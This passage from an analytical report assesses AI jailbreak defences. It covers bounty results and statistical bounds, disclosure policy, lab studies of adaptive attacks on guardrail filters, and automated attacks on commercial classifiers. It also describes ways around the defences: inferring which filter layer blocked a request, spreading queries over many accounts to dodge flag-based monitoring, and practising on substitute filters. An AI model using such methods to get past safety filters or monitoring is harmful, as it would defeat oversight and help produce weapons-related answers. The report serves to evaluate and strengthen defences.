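| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rates fall steadily, but they are based on very few breaks. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, its share of the 14 breaks found in the two systems would still be this small about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the single classifier gives about 25%. The evidence suggests that the newer designs are stronger but doesn't prove it, and there are too few breaks to rank the last three.

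Anthropic also changed more than the filters before testing the two-stage version. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones with their scoring rubrics for practice, and raised the top prize to $35,000. It moved prize money from partial successes to universal ones and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the full detail. These changes should have made the later tests harder for the filters to withstand, which counts in favour of the final system.

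Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report that software bugs produced working jailbreaks during development. In the first bounty, for example, the system let text through after the filter had flagged it. They advise testing the complete system rather than the classifier alone. They still use human testers because a team that optimises against automated tests can end up with a filter that works only on those tests.

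### The bounty before Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers for cyberattacks and much broader ones for biology and chemistry. Before the launch, it ran an external bounty, and participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any method that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Outside red-teaming organisations also failed to find one that worked on long agentic tasks.

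The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile made progress towards a universal jailbreak during what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. A tally of complete jailbreaks would omit this partial progress, but Anthropic reported it alongside its own clean result. Anthropic added that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough for it to detect an attacker before much harm is done. Within days, the US government had forced the model offline over a reported jailbreak.

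### What zero successes prove

A bounty without a success still puts a limit on how easy the filter can be to break. Suppose that every hour of work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, and call the average number of discoveries per hour r. The probability of finding none in T hours is then e^(−rT). If r is large, a clean result would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of r that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time:

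e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

Red teamers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of success is 3/3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the result can't rule out a rate that high, and ten people working full time put in 1,000 hours in under a month.

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound |
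|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, 2025 paper | 3,000 | 0 | one per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | one per 780 hours |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 1,736 | 0 | one per 580 hours |
| Fable 5, before launch | 1,000 | 0 | one per 330 hours |

For the public challenge the bound is 4.74/T, because it must allow for the one success. Although that test found a universal jailbreak, it gives a tighter bound than the two most recent tests, which found none, because it lasted longer. "No universal jailbreak found" means little without the number of hours tested. The 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's launch rule out only filters that one person working full-time would break within about two months.

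### Why uniform effort is a weak assumption

A few people are much better at finding jailbreaks than the rest, and the bound doesn't account for this. Suppose experts contribute 1% of the work in a 3,000-hour bounty and find a universal jailbreak once every 50 hours on average, while everybody else never finds one. The experts put in 30 hours between them, so the bounty has a 55% chance of ending without a success. The average rate across all participants is one per 5,000 hours, which is well within the bound, but a single expert attacking the filter would need only about 50 hours.

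The bound therefore applies to the average hour in the programme, and an attacker may be very different from the average participant. For example, experts outside the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage filters found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. The experts' automated tools also make hours a less reliable measure of effort, because one person can set a program to make thousands of attempts overnight.

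People also improve as they go. In the public challenge, all four complete passes came on the last two of seven days. If each pass had been equally likely to come at any time in the week, the chance of that would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Learning is only part of the explanation, because participants had to work through the levels and the prizes may have drawn in more effort later on. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have reported no complete passes from perhaps 2,600 hours of work.

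A filter looks stronger when the same number of testing hours is spread over many people than when it is concentrated in a few. Participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, by the central estimate, while the later universal break of the single classifier took one person 100 hours. A programme in which most people stop after a few days is therefore weak evidence of how a filter would hold up against an attacker who is prepared to spend months.

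Red teams and bug bounties can also overstate how easily real attackers would get past a filter. Invited participants know how the system works, receive feedback on their answers and face no risk of arrest. On a live service, account-level monitoring might end an attack long before it reached 100 hours.

### Who takes part and what the terms leave out

Anthropic had to screen applicants for ethical judgement, which excluded the kind of people the filters are meant to stop. The participants were not necessarily weaker attackers than criminals or spies would be. But no bounty has tested the filters against the kind of full-time team that a government agency or well-funded group could assign.

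Anthropic paid a modest $95,000 in the first bounty, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work, and nearly $3,000 of that was for completing surveys about hours. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks with better incentives, since they could earn their reward with answers that had only half the detail. A prize for universal jailbreaks also gives people little reason to look for an attack that answers one crucial question, though that answer may be all a trained chemist needs.

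Secrecy rules probably keep some capable people away. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that both Anthropic and OpenAI make participants in their weapons-related bounties sign non-disclosure agreements with no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its consent. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the subject matched their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Nobody knows how many others stayed away for the same reason, so the hours spent on red teaming can't be corrected for their absence.

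Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an agreement should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They want researchers to be free to tell governments and other developers about a jailbreak immediately, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix. The current terms don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

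They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished rubrics, even though a developer that advertises its resistance to red-teaming benefits from defining success strictly. In the February challenge, for example, Anthropic alone decided that one of the four complete passes was universal. It published its reasons for the borderline case, which is more than most bounties do, but outsiders could not check them against the jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and both writers have reported jailbreaks, so they know the system well but also have an interest in changing it.

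Red teams and bug bounties test how well a filter resists attack, so they don't reveal where the company has failed to switch it on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports one such failure, an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report.

### What happens to a report

A bounty improves a filter only if the developer acts on what people find. Researchers who aren't in a bounty often have nowhere to send their findings. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any formal route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, which cover problems such as stolen data and broken logins.

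In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the email address the company gives for problems with its models. The message included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason for such silence, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason.

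Google holds that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and don't suit a disclosure programme, so it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Filters support their argument to some extent, because a company can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. But quick fixes have limits. The weakness in Anthropic's first design went away only when the company changed the information the classifier received.

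Anthropic has since opened a second channel, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish the findings after settling the timing with Anthropic, and inform other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome this and ask for the same in biology and chemistry. They eventually want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and alert every affected developer. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

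That centre has already handled some jailbreaks. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned of two techniques, one known as Inception, that worked on several companies' models. A complaint against Anthropic that became public in December 2026 centres on the same technique. According to the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher had reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and the company had marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, the researcher tried Inception again with the same prompts and found that it still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer further reports.

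The researcher appears to be Dave Kuszmar. iGuRu.gr links to his article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. The news aggregator AInauten summarises Kuszmar's argument as a call for slower deployment, more openness and large-scale research into the safety of language models.

The complaint is one side's account, and "resolved" may have meant only that Anthropic had closed the file. It is also weak evidence about the classifiers. iGuRu.gr lists dangerous answers from the models in the study but doesn't show which came from Claude. The answers include instructions for firebombs and methamphetamine, which are outside the weapons subjects that Anthropic's constitution covers, and advice on enriching uranium, which is within them. A jailbreak that gets a firebomb recipe may have bypassed only the model's refusals. If the account is right, though, a known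 technique still worked more than a year and a half after a public warning, and anyone who had read about it could have used it without having to find a jailbreak themselves.

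## Laboratory tests of published defences

Bounties test systems that only the developer can examine, but many other defences are public, and researchers can run them on their own machines. They can control what the attacker sees and how many attempts it gets, and repeat the attack with the defence switched off. Most published defences have done badly in such tests, though several of the figures are weaker evidence about commercial filters than they first appear.

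### Fixed lists of attacks

Researchers usually test a defence by static evaluation, using a fixed list of published jailbreaks that do not change in response to the defence. Luo and Han controlled the number of attempts more carefully than most, but they also tested their combinations of input and output filters on ready-made attacks.

A filter may score well on public test prompts because it was trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that its training data included public prompts. Part of the drop may also reflect harder cases, since many of the new prompts presented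 a harmful request as research or ordinary business.

Some defences fail even against a fixed list of attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six input-side defences on 100 public jailbreaks written in ordinary language. A filter that looks for statistically odd text flagged nothing in 3,000 trials. A monitor that follows a conversation over several turns missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

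A filter that does well on ready-made attacks can still fail almost completely against an attack tuned to defeat it. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), an attacker with white-box access used 50 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged all 50 when the attack targeted only the language model, but only one when the attack also targeted the filter on the same budget. Outsiders don't have white-box access to a company's private filter, so this is close to a worst case.

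### Twelve defences

The broadest test of this kind is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the twelve. The team gave its attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, however many resources that took.

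Eight of the twelve defences are not filters of the kind companies put around their models. Three add protective instructions to the prompt, and adaptive attacks beat each of them at least 95% of the time. Another three train the model on known attacks, and attacks on these succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. The last two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Against one of them, MELON, an automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

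The other four defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is a closed product, and the rest are small open classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tested all four against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its own user. Detecting these instructions is a different task from recognising dangerous chemistry in an answer. The automated attacker had up to 800 queries per scenario. It saw whether the filter had flagged each attempt and the filter's confidence score, which is more than an ordinary user sees.

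These are the results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

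Only PIGuard gave near-perfect protection against the fixed attack and then failed against the adaptive one. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly stopped even the fixed attack. PIGuard also performed best against the adaptive attacker, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place.

The 2026 paper *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* includes PIGuard among defences that looked strong against fixed attacks. In the paper's tests, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. However, these ran on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, while the fixed attacks ran on 420, so success rates for the two kinds of attack aren't directly comparable.

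The filters slowed the attacker down. The median successful attack took 13 queries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with a filter. A service that cut users off after 20 queries would have prevented at least half of the successful attacks on each filter, unless the attacker had several accounts.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of filter. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no filter succeeded in 75% of scenarios, close to the 71% for Gemini with PIGuard. Adding PromptGuard to GPT-5 Mini did not change the rate, while adding PIGuard lowered it to 49%.

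### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who presented their work at USENIX Security in 2026, also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker faced. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the human attackers, because hundreds of people could try a scenario that the automated attacker ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about as well as the automated attacker, and the other two did worse than it. The human attackers as a group did better than the best individual or the automated attacker because different people found different weaknesses.

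A developer who had tested only with the automated attacker would have wrongly judged about nine of the 29 scenarios to be safe. That gap may have narrowed since, because the automated attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and newer models are more capable. The competition also gave human attackers unusual help by letting them watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it dealt with their text, but didn't tell them whether a defence was present.

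### Attacking one layer at a time

None of those four filters was part of a pipeline like Anthropic's, with one filter on the request and another on the answer. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open version of such a pipeline to attack. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the research. The pipeline protected Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model.

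In one study's comparison of filters, Gemma 2, a general-purpose model given only written instructions and a few examples, outperformed Google's ShieldGemma, the best purpose-built filter. This is surprising because ShieldGemma is a version of Gemma 2 with extra training for filtering. When Gemma 2 filtered both inputs and outputs, none of the ready-made attacks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent use, even though the strongest attack had 40 attempts at each request.

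An adaptive attack that targeted the layers one at a time then succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The attacker had black-box access but could also tell which layer had blocked each attempt. Preparing the attack took 507 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. It also took at least 800,000 queries, based on the published settings, which is more than twice the number of chats in Anthropic's week-long public challenge. A commercial service would have many chances to notice such an attacker.

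The test favoured the defender in another respect, because McKenzie and colleagues set the filters to block 15% of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's designs at a blocking rate of 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The two figures come from different sets of requests and aren't directly comparable, but 15% is too high for any company to sell as a general assistant. The pipeline would probably have been easier to break at a lower, more practical rate.

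McKenzie and colleagues also tested an attacker who couldn't tell which layer had blocked a request. This attacker practised on a separate pipeline built from a different model, then used the finished attack on the real target. The attack succeeded on 33% of requests after 15 hours of chip time. The target received 40 queries per request, which would give account-level monitoring much less to detect.

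The 33% figure is probably too high for an outsider, because the researchers saved time by choosing attacks based on tests against the target's individual filters, which an outsider couldn't run. The output filter also checked the answer only once it was complete. McKenzie and colleagues say this version of the attack would not work against a filter that checks text as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

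They recommend making all refusals look the same, whether from a filter or the model. They also suggest running every layer even after one has flagged a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer flagged it. When they wrote, Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect signs. The fall from 71% to 33% suggests that hiding this information would help, but it doesn't show by how much, because the two attackers also used different methods and very different amounts of computing. Uniform refusals would also be less useful to honest developers.

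### Trying again and learning

An adaptive attacker makes more attempts than a fixed list of attacks and can learn from each one. Two studies from 2026 make it possible to separate the effects of these two advantages.

In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker 120 attempts at each harmful request. The attacker had black-box access to Llama-3-8B behind one of three open input filters. One version of the attacker stayed the same throughout, and the other retrained itself between rounds on earlier results.

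| Input filter | One attempt | 120 attempts, no learning | 120 attempts, learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 6.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 4.5% | 45.5% | 59.0% |

Each filter lowered the success rate by 14 to 19 percentage points, whether or not the attacker learned. Learning added about 13 points in every row, so an attacker that learned and faced a filter succeeded nearly as often as one that did not learn and faced no filter. Most of the attacker's gain came from repeated attempts. Against Llama Guard 3, going from one attempt to 120 added 44.5 points, and learning added another 12.5.

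These rates are probably inflated, because the classifier that scored the results had also guided the attacker's training. Hu and colleagues had an independent model re-score one set of unfiltered attacks on Llama-3-8B by a stricter standard that required useful answers. The learning attacker's success rate fell from 66% to 31%, but was still higher than that of the attacker that didn't learn, which fell to 25.5%.

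*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defence with two parts. It surrounds each request with safety instructions, then has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it looks harmful. This resembles a true output filter but takes fewer resources because it doesn't use a separate classifier. The researchers tested the defence on 300 harmful requests, first as a fixed list and then with an automated black-box attacker that had ten attempts at each request.

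| Model and defence | Fixed list | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered defence | 4.0% | 11.7% |

When the attacker had ten attempts, the defence prevented about three-quarters of the successful attacks on Llama but only about two-fifths of those on Qwen. Bayoumi and colleagues note that a model checking its own output can catch only what it recognises as harmful. That may explain the poor result on Qwen, but it doesn't fully explain the good result on Llama. A simple safety reminder in the prompt, with no check on the answer, had already limited the attacker's success rate on Llama to 16.3%, and the difference between that and the defence's 11.7% could be chance. Llama may follow safety instructions more reliably.

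The output check was the more efficient part of the defence. On Qwen's fixed list it cut attack success from 18.3% to 9.7%, while adding a second kind of input instruction to the first had lowered it by only about two points. Of 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the full defence refused 49 on Qwen and 64 on Llama. The output check accounted for only 16 and 4 of those refusals, respectively.

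An earlier version of the defence used a classifier to pick out risky requests and protected the model only against those. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of successful attacks. Any two-stage filter faces the same danger unless its first stage flags exchanges readily, as Anthropic's does.

Bayoumi and colleagues also tested how much the attacker gained by reading the model's replies. They repeated the attack on 100 requests to Qwen and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still beat the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much.

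The STACK study's advice seems to conflict with this result because the study tested a very different attacker. An attacker with only ten attempts has little time to learn from the replies, so hiding them makes little difference. The STACK attacker developed its method from hundreds of thousands of small signals about which layer had blocked a request. Repetition alone had failed against the same pipeline, where 40 ready-made attempts per request produced no successes. An attacker can break a weak filter through repetition, so less informative refusals matter more for a strong filter, which an attacker has to study first.

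### A filter that never leaked

One output filter survived a long adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secret codes in a chatbot's instructions and used an automated black-box attacker to try to extract them. The filter blocked any reply that contained text from those instructions. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, half of them with other defences also switched on. An input filter that combined fixed rules with a language model leaked the secrets after about 390 attacks.

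However, the test could hardly have found a leak, because its scoring checked only for the exact text that the filter blocked. A reply that gave a secret in disguised form would have passed the filter and counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells tests of such defences. The approach also depends on a short list of forbidden strings, and nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

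The defences that failed typically leaked almost nothing for a long time, then nearly everything in a single round. One that relied on repeated safety instructions looked strong after 250 attacks and broke only after about 2,770. If commercial filters fail in the same abrupt way, testers who see few leaks in the first few weeks would still know little about how close an attacker is to succeeding.

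### How far the results apply to commercial filters

The success rates themselves don't carry over to deployed filters such as Anthropic's. Most of the filters tested are small and cover many kinds of harm, while Anthropic trains its own on a few dangerous subjects. Anyone can download the open filters and practise on them in private, and laboratory attackers don't risk losing an account. Attacks developed on one system also often fail on another. Bayoumi and colleagues tried each attack that had beaten the defended Qwen once on Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% worked.

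These tests also make the filters look stronger than they would be in practice. The STACK pipeline blocked far more harmless requests than would be acceptable in a product, and PIGuard stopped an agent from doing much of its work. Several of the attackers were weak. Bayoumi and colleagues, for example, used a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card and spent about four minutes on each request. A well-funded attacker could use a much better model for much longer.

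The gap between fixed and adaptive tests also appears in commercial models, though attacks succeed less often. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li attacked leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 adaptive rounds. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, and adaptive ones clearly did better. Both studies mainly tested the models' own resistance, so the closest evidence for a commercial filter is still the contrast between Anthropic's public challenge and its earlier test on machine-written attacks.

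## Independent tests of commercial systems

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from most of the leading developers and found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tried. Because reporting only whether a system broke would not distinguish between these systems, many evaluators also report how much effort a jailbreak took, in hours, queries or dollars. These measures fit Anthropic's stated aim of making attacks slow and costly.

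### Hours of expert work

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's red team broke one model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack the team already knew. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours to break.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Chance of such a gap if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours | 2% |
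| One model, on other harmful subjects and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 3% |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 9% |

The last column is a rough check on whether luck could explain each gap. If two systems are equally hard and every minute of work has the same chance of success, the second takes at least k times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + k). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the first two gaps. It could more easily explain the third, especially since that comparison takes the extremes from several developers.

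The second row shows that protection varies by subject. Developers have put most of their effort into a few subjects, so a model can withstand hours of expert attacks on biological weapons but fail within minutes on another subject. Davies thinks this explains why public reports conflict. A company can truthfully call a new model robust on the subjects it protects, while users post screenshots of the same model producing other harmful text.

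More capable models are only slightly harder to break. Davies compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, with their robustness in a public attack competition. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies acknowledges that GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and a better one might show a stronger link. But a weak link fits the other evidence, since the time needed for a break rose about 40-fold in six months. Davies attributes such gains to deliberate investment in separate classifiers and in training for robustness.

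Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", partly because the institute's team develops better attacks as defences improve. An hour of its work in 2026 probably achieves more than an hour in 2024. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts using a custom algorithm on a chatbot that had refused to help make anthrax. If the testers are getting faster, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours understates how much the safeguards improved. But the rise may also overstate the improvement, because the institute reports its attacks to the companies, which then fix the weaknesses. Later models may therefore resist this team's usual methods better than they would resist a stranger's.

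UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) summarises the assessment the institute published in December 2025, which also found weaknesses in every system and large differences between companies. The institute's 2026 results on cyberattacks show no clear further rise in the time needed to develop a jailbreak. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

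OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100 chip-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the model's system card. OpenAI fixed those attacks before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

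### An automated attack on two commercial filters

Those hours were all skilled human work, but in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an attack that runs without it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes it as the first fully automated attack to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier one. It was also the first attack to beat OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 without starting from human-written jailbreaks.

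The attack has black-box access and learns only whether the filter flagged each query. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, tested it on questions about biological misuse, with these results:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the version attacked | November 27, 2025 | November 6–7, 2025 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
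| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average score with basic extra prompting | 68% | not reported |
| Best score in 50 tries per question, without extra prompting | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many of the required technical details an answer contained, and they were zero without the attack. The averages leave out attempts that returned no answer, so an attacker's typical attempt would score somewhat lower. The jailbreaks still worked on questions that were not used to develop them, and Anthropic confirmed that the one against its filters would have counted as universal in its bug bounty.

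The attack targeted only the filters. To get past the models' own refusals, Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak found by a person, which they describe as much easier to develop than the attack on the filters. Most of the difficulty in attacking these two systems was therefore in getting past the filters.

The number of queries also gives some idea of how strong the filters were. The same attack needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries to beat a simple filter made by giving written instructions to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and more than 20 times as many to beat Anthropic's filters. Random attempts that made no use of earlier results failed even against the simple filter, so persistence alone would not have been enough.

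Needing many queries does little to stop an attacker, because queries are cheap. Each query to Claude cost about a twentieth of a cent, and at ten times that price the whole attack would still cost only $3,300.

The institute withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the method, and it told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced the attack and developed countermeasures. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop attacks of this kind, because it regards the attack as a general search method rather than a single flaw that a developer can fix.

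### Monitoring across many requests

A filter that judges one exchange at a time treats the last of 660,000 queries the same way as the first, but a company that counts them would notice the attack long before the last one. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and the institute says an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags.

Suppose a company closes every account that collects 20 flags. If the filter had flagged all 660,000 queries, the attacker would have needed 33,000 accounts. Some queries got through, so the true number of flags is lower. If half were flagged, the attacker would have needed 16,500 accounts, and if a tenth were, 3,300. Even at $1 per account, 16,500 accounts would cost 50 times as much as the queries themselves.

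Counting flags works well because attackers trigger filters far more often than ordinary customers do. Anthropic's newest design flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a customer would collect 20 flags in about 40,000 requests, while an attacker with half of all queries flagged would collect them in about 40. But flags on harmless requests aren't spread evenly among customers. A virologist with one request in ten flagged would reach a 20-flag limit after about 200 requests, so a company can't ban everyone who reaches that limit.

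An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts so that none looks unusual. The institute therefore recommends "batch-level monitoring", which looks for suspicious patterns across all traffic. Thousands of new accounts sending similar requests might stand out even if each had only a few flags.

Monitoring is most useful while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. A finished jailbreak triggers few flags, and the attacker can give it to someone whose account has a clean record. The attacker can also search using a substitute for the company's filter, as in the STACK study, leaving the company much less to detect.

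OpenAI already analyses usage after the fact to find and disrupt misuse. It also made GPT-6 Astra's safeguards better at taking account of earlier conversations, and trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The institute's attack can't show how much difference such measures make, because the institute's exemption switched off the most important one. Most outside testers face the same problem. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, trying to get harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and legal protection for researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Testers without the company's permission risk a ban, but an exemption removes part of the defence they are trying to test.

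### The AI Security Leaderboard

The institute's figures come from different attacks at different times, so they can't be used to rank developers. FAR.AI designed its AI Security Leaderboard for that purpose, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced the first results in July. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies, through the programming interfaces that paying customers use.

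They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that their experienced red-teamer chose. The target requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests per domain. Half were technical questions that outside experts reviewed, and half were simpler requests with an obviously harmful purpose.

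A combination that passed the first screening on eight requests was then tested on 24 others. If it worked on at least half of those, it was tested on all 72. To count as a universal jailbreak, it had to work on 75% of the full set.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost per universal jailbreak | Estimated cost of finding the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
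| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206, but over $14,200 for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581, but over $14,200 for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI announced that Grok and Gemini could each be jailbroken for under $300. That figure is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the last column estimates the cost of finding it. By that estimate, jailbreaking Gemini costs slightly more than $300 even in its weakest domain.

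The weakest domain can depend on which of the two measures is used. For Grok, the average cost per universal jailbreak was lowest for cyberattacks, at $24, but the estimated cost of finding a first jailbreak, excluding biology, was highest there, at $206. One likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates, which only the second estimate discounts.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the estimated prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the main assumptions behind their estimates, Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two remained far more expensive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in the test, so the good results aren't limited to one release from each company.

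### How to read the $14,200

No combination worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues could not calculate a cost from successes. They instead used the same reasoning that sets a limit when a bounty has no winners. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are. An attacker choosing at random would then have to try more than 330 combinations on average. Multiplying 330 by the price of testing each combination gives the $14,200.

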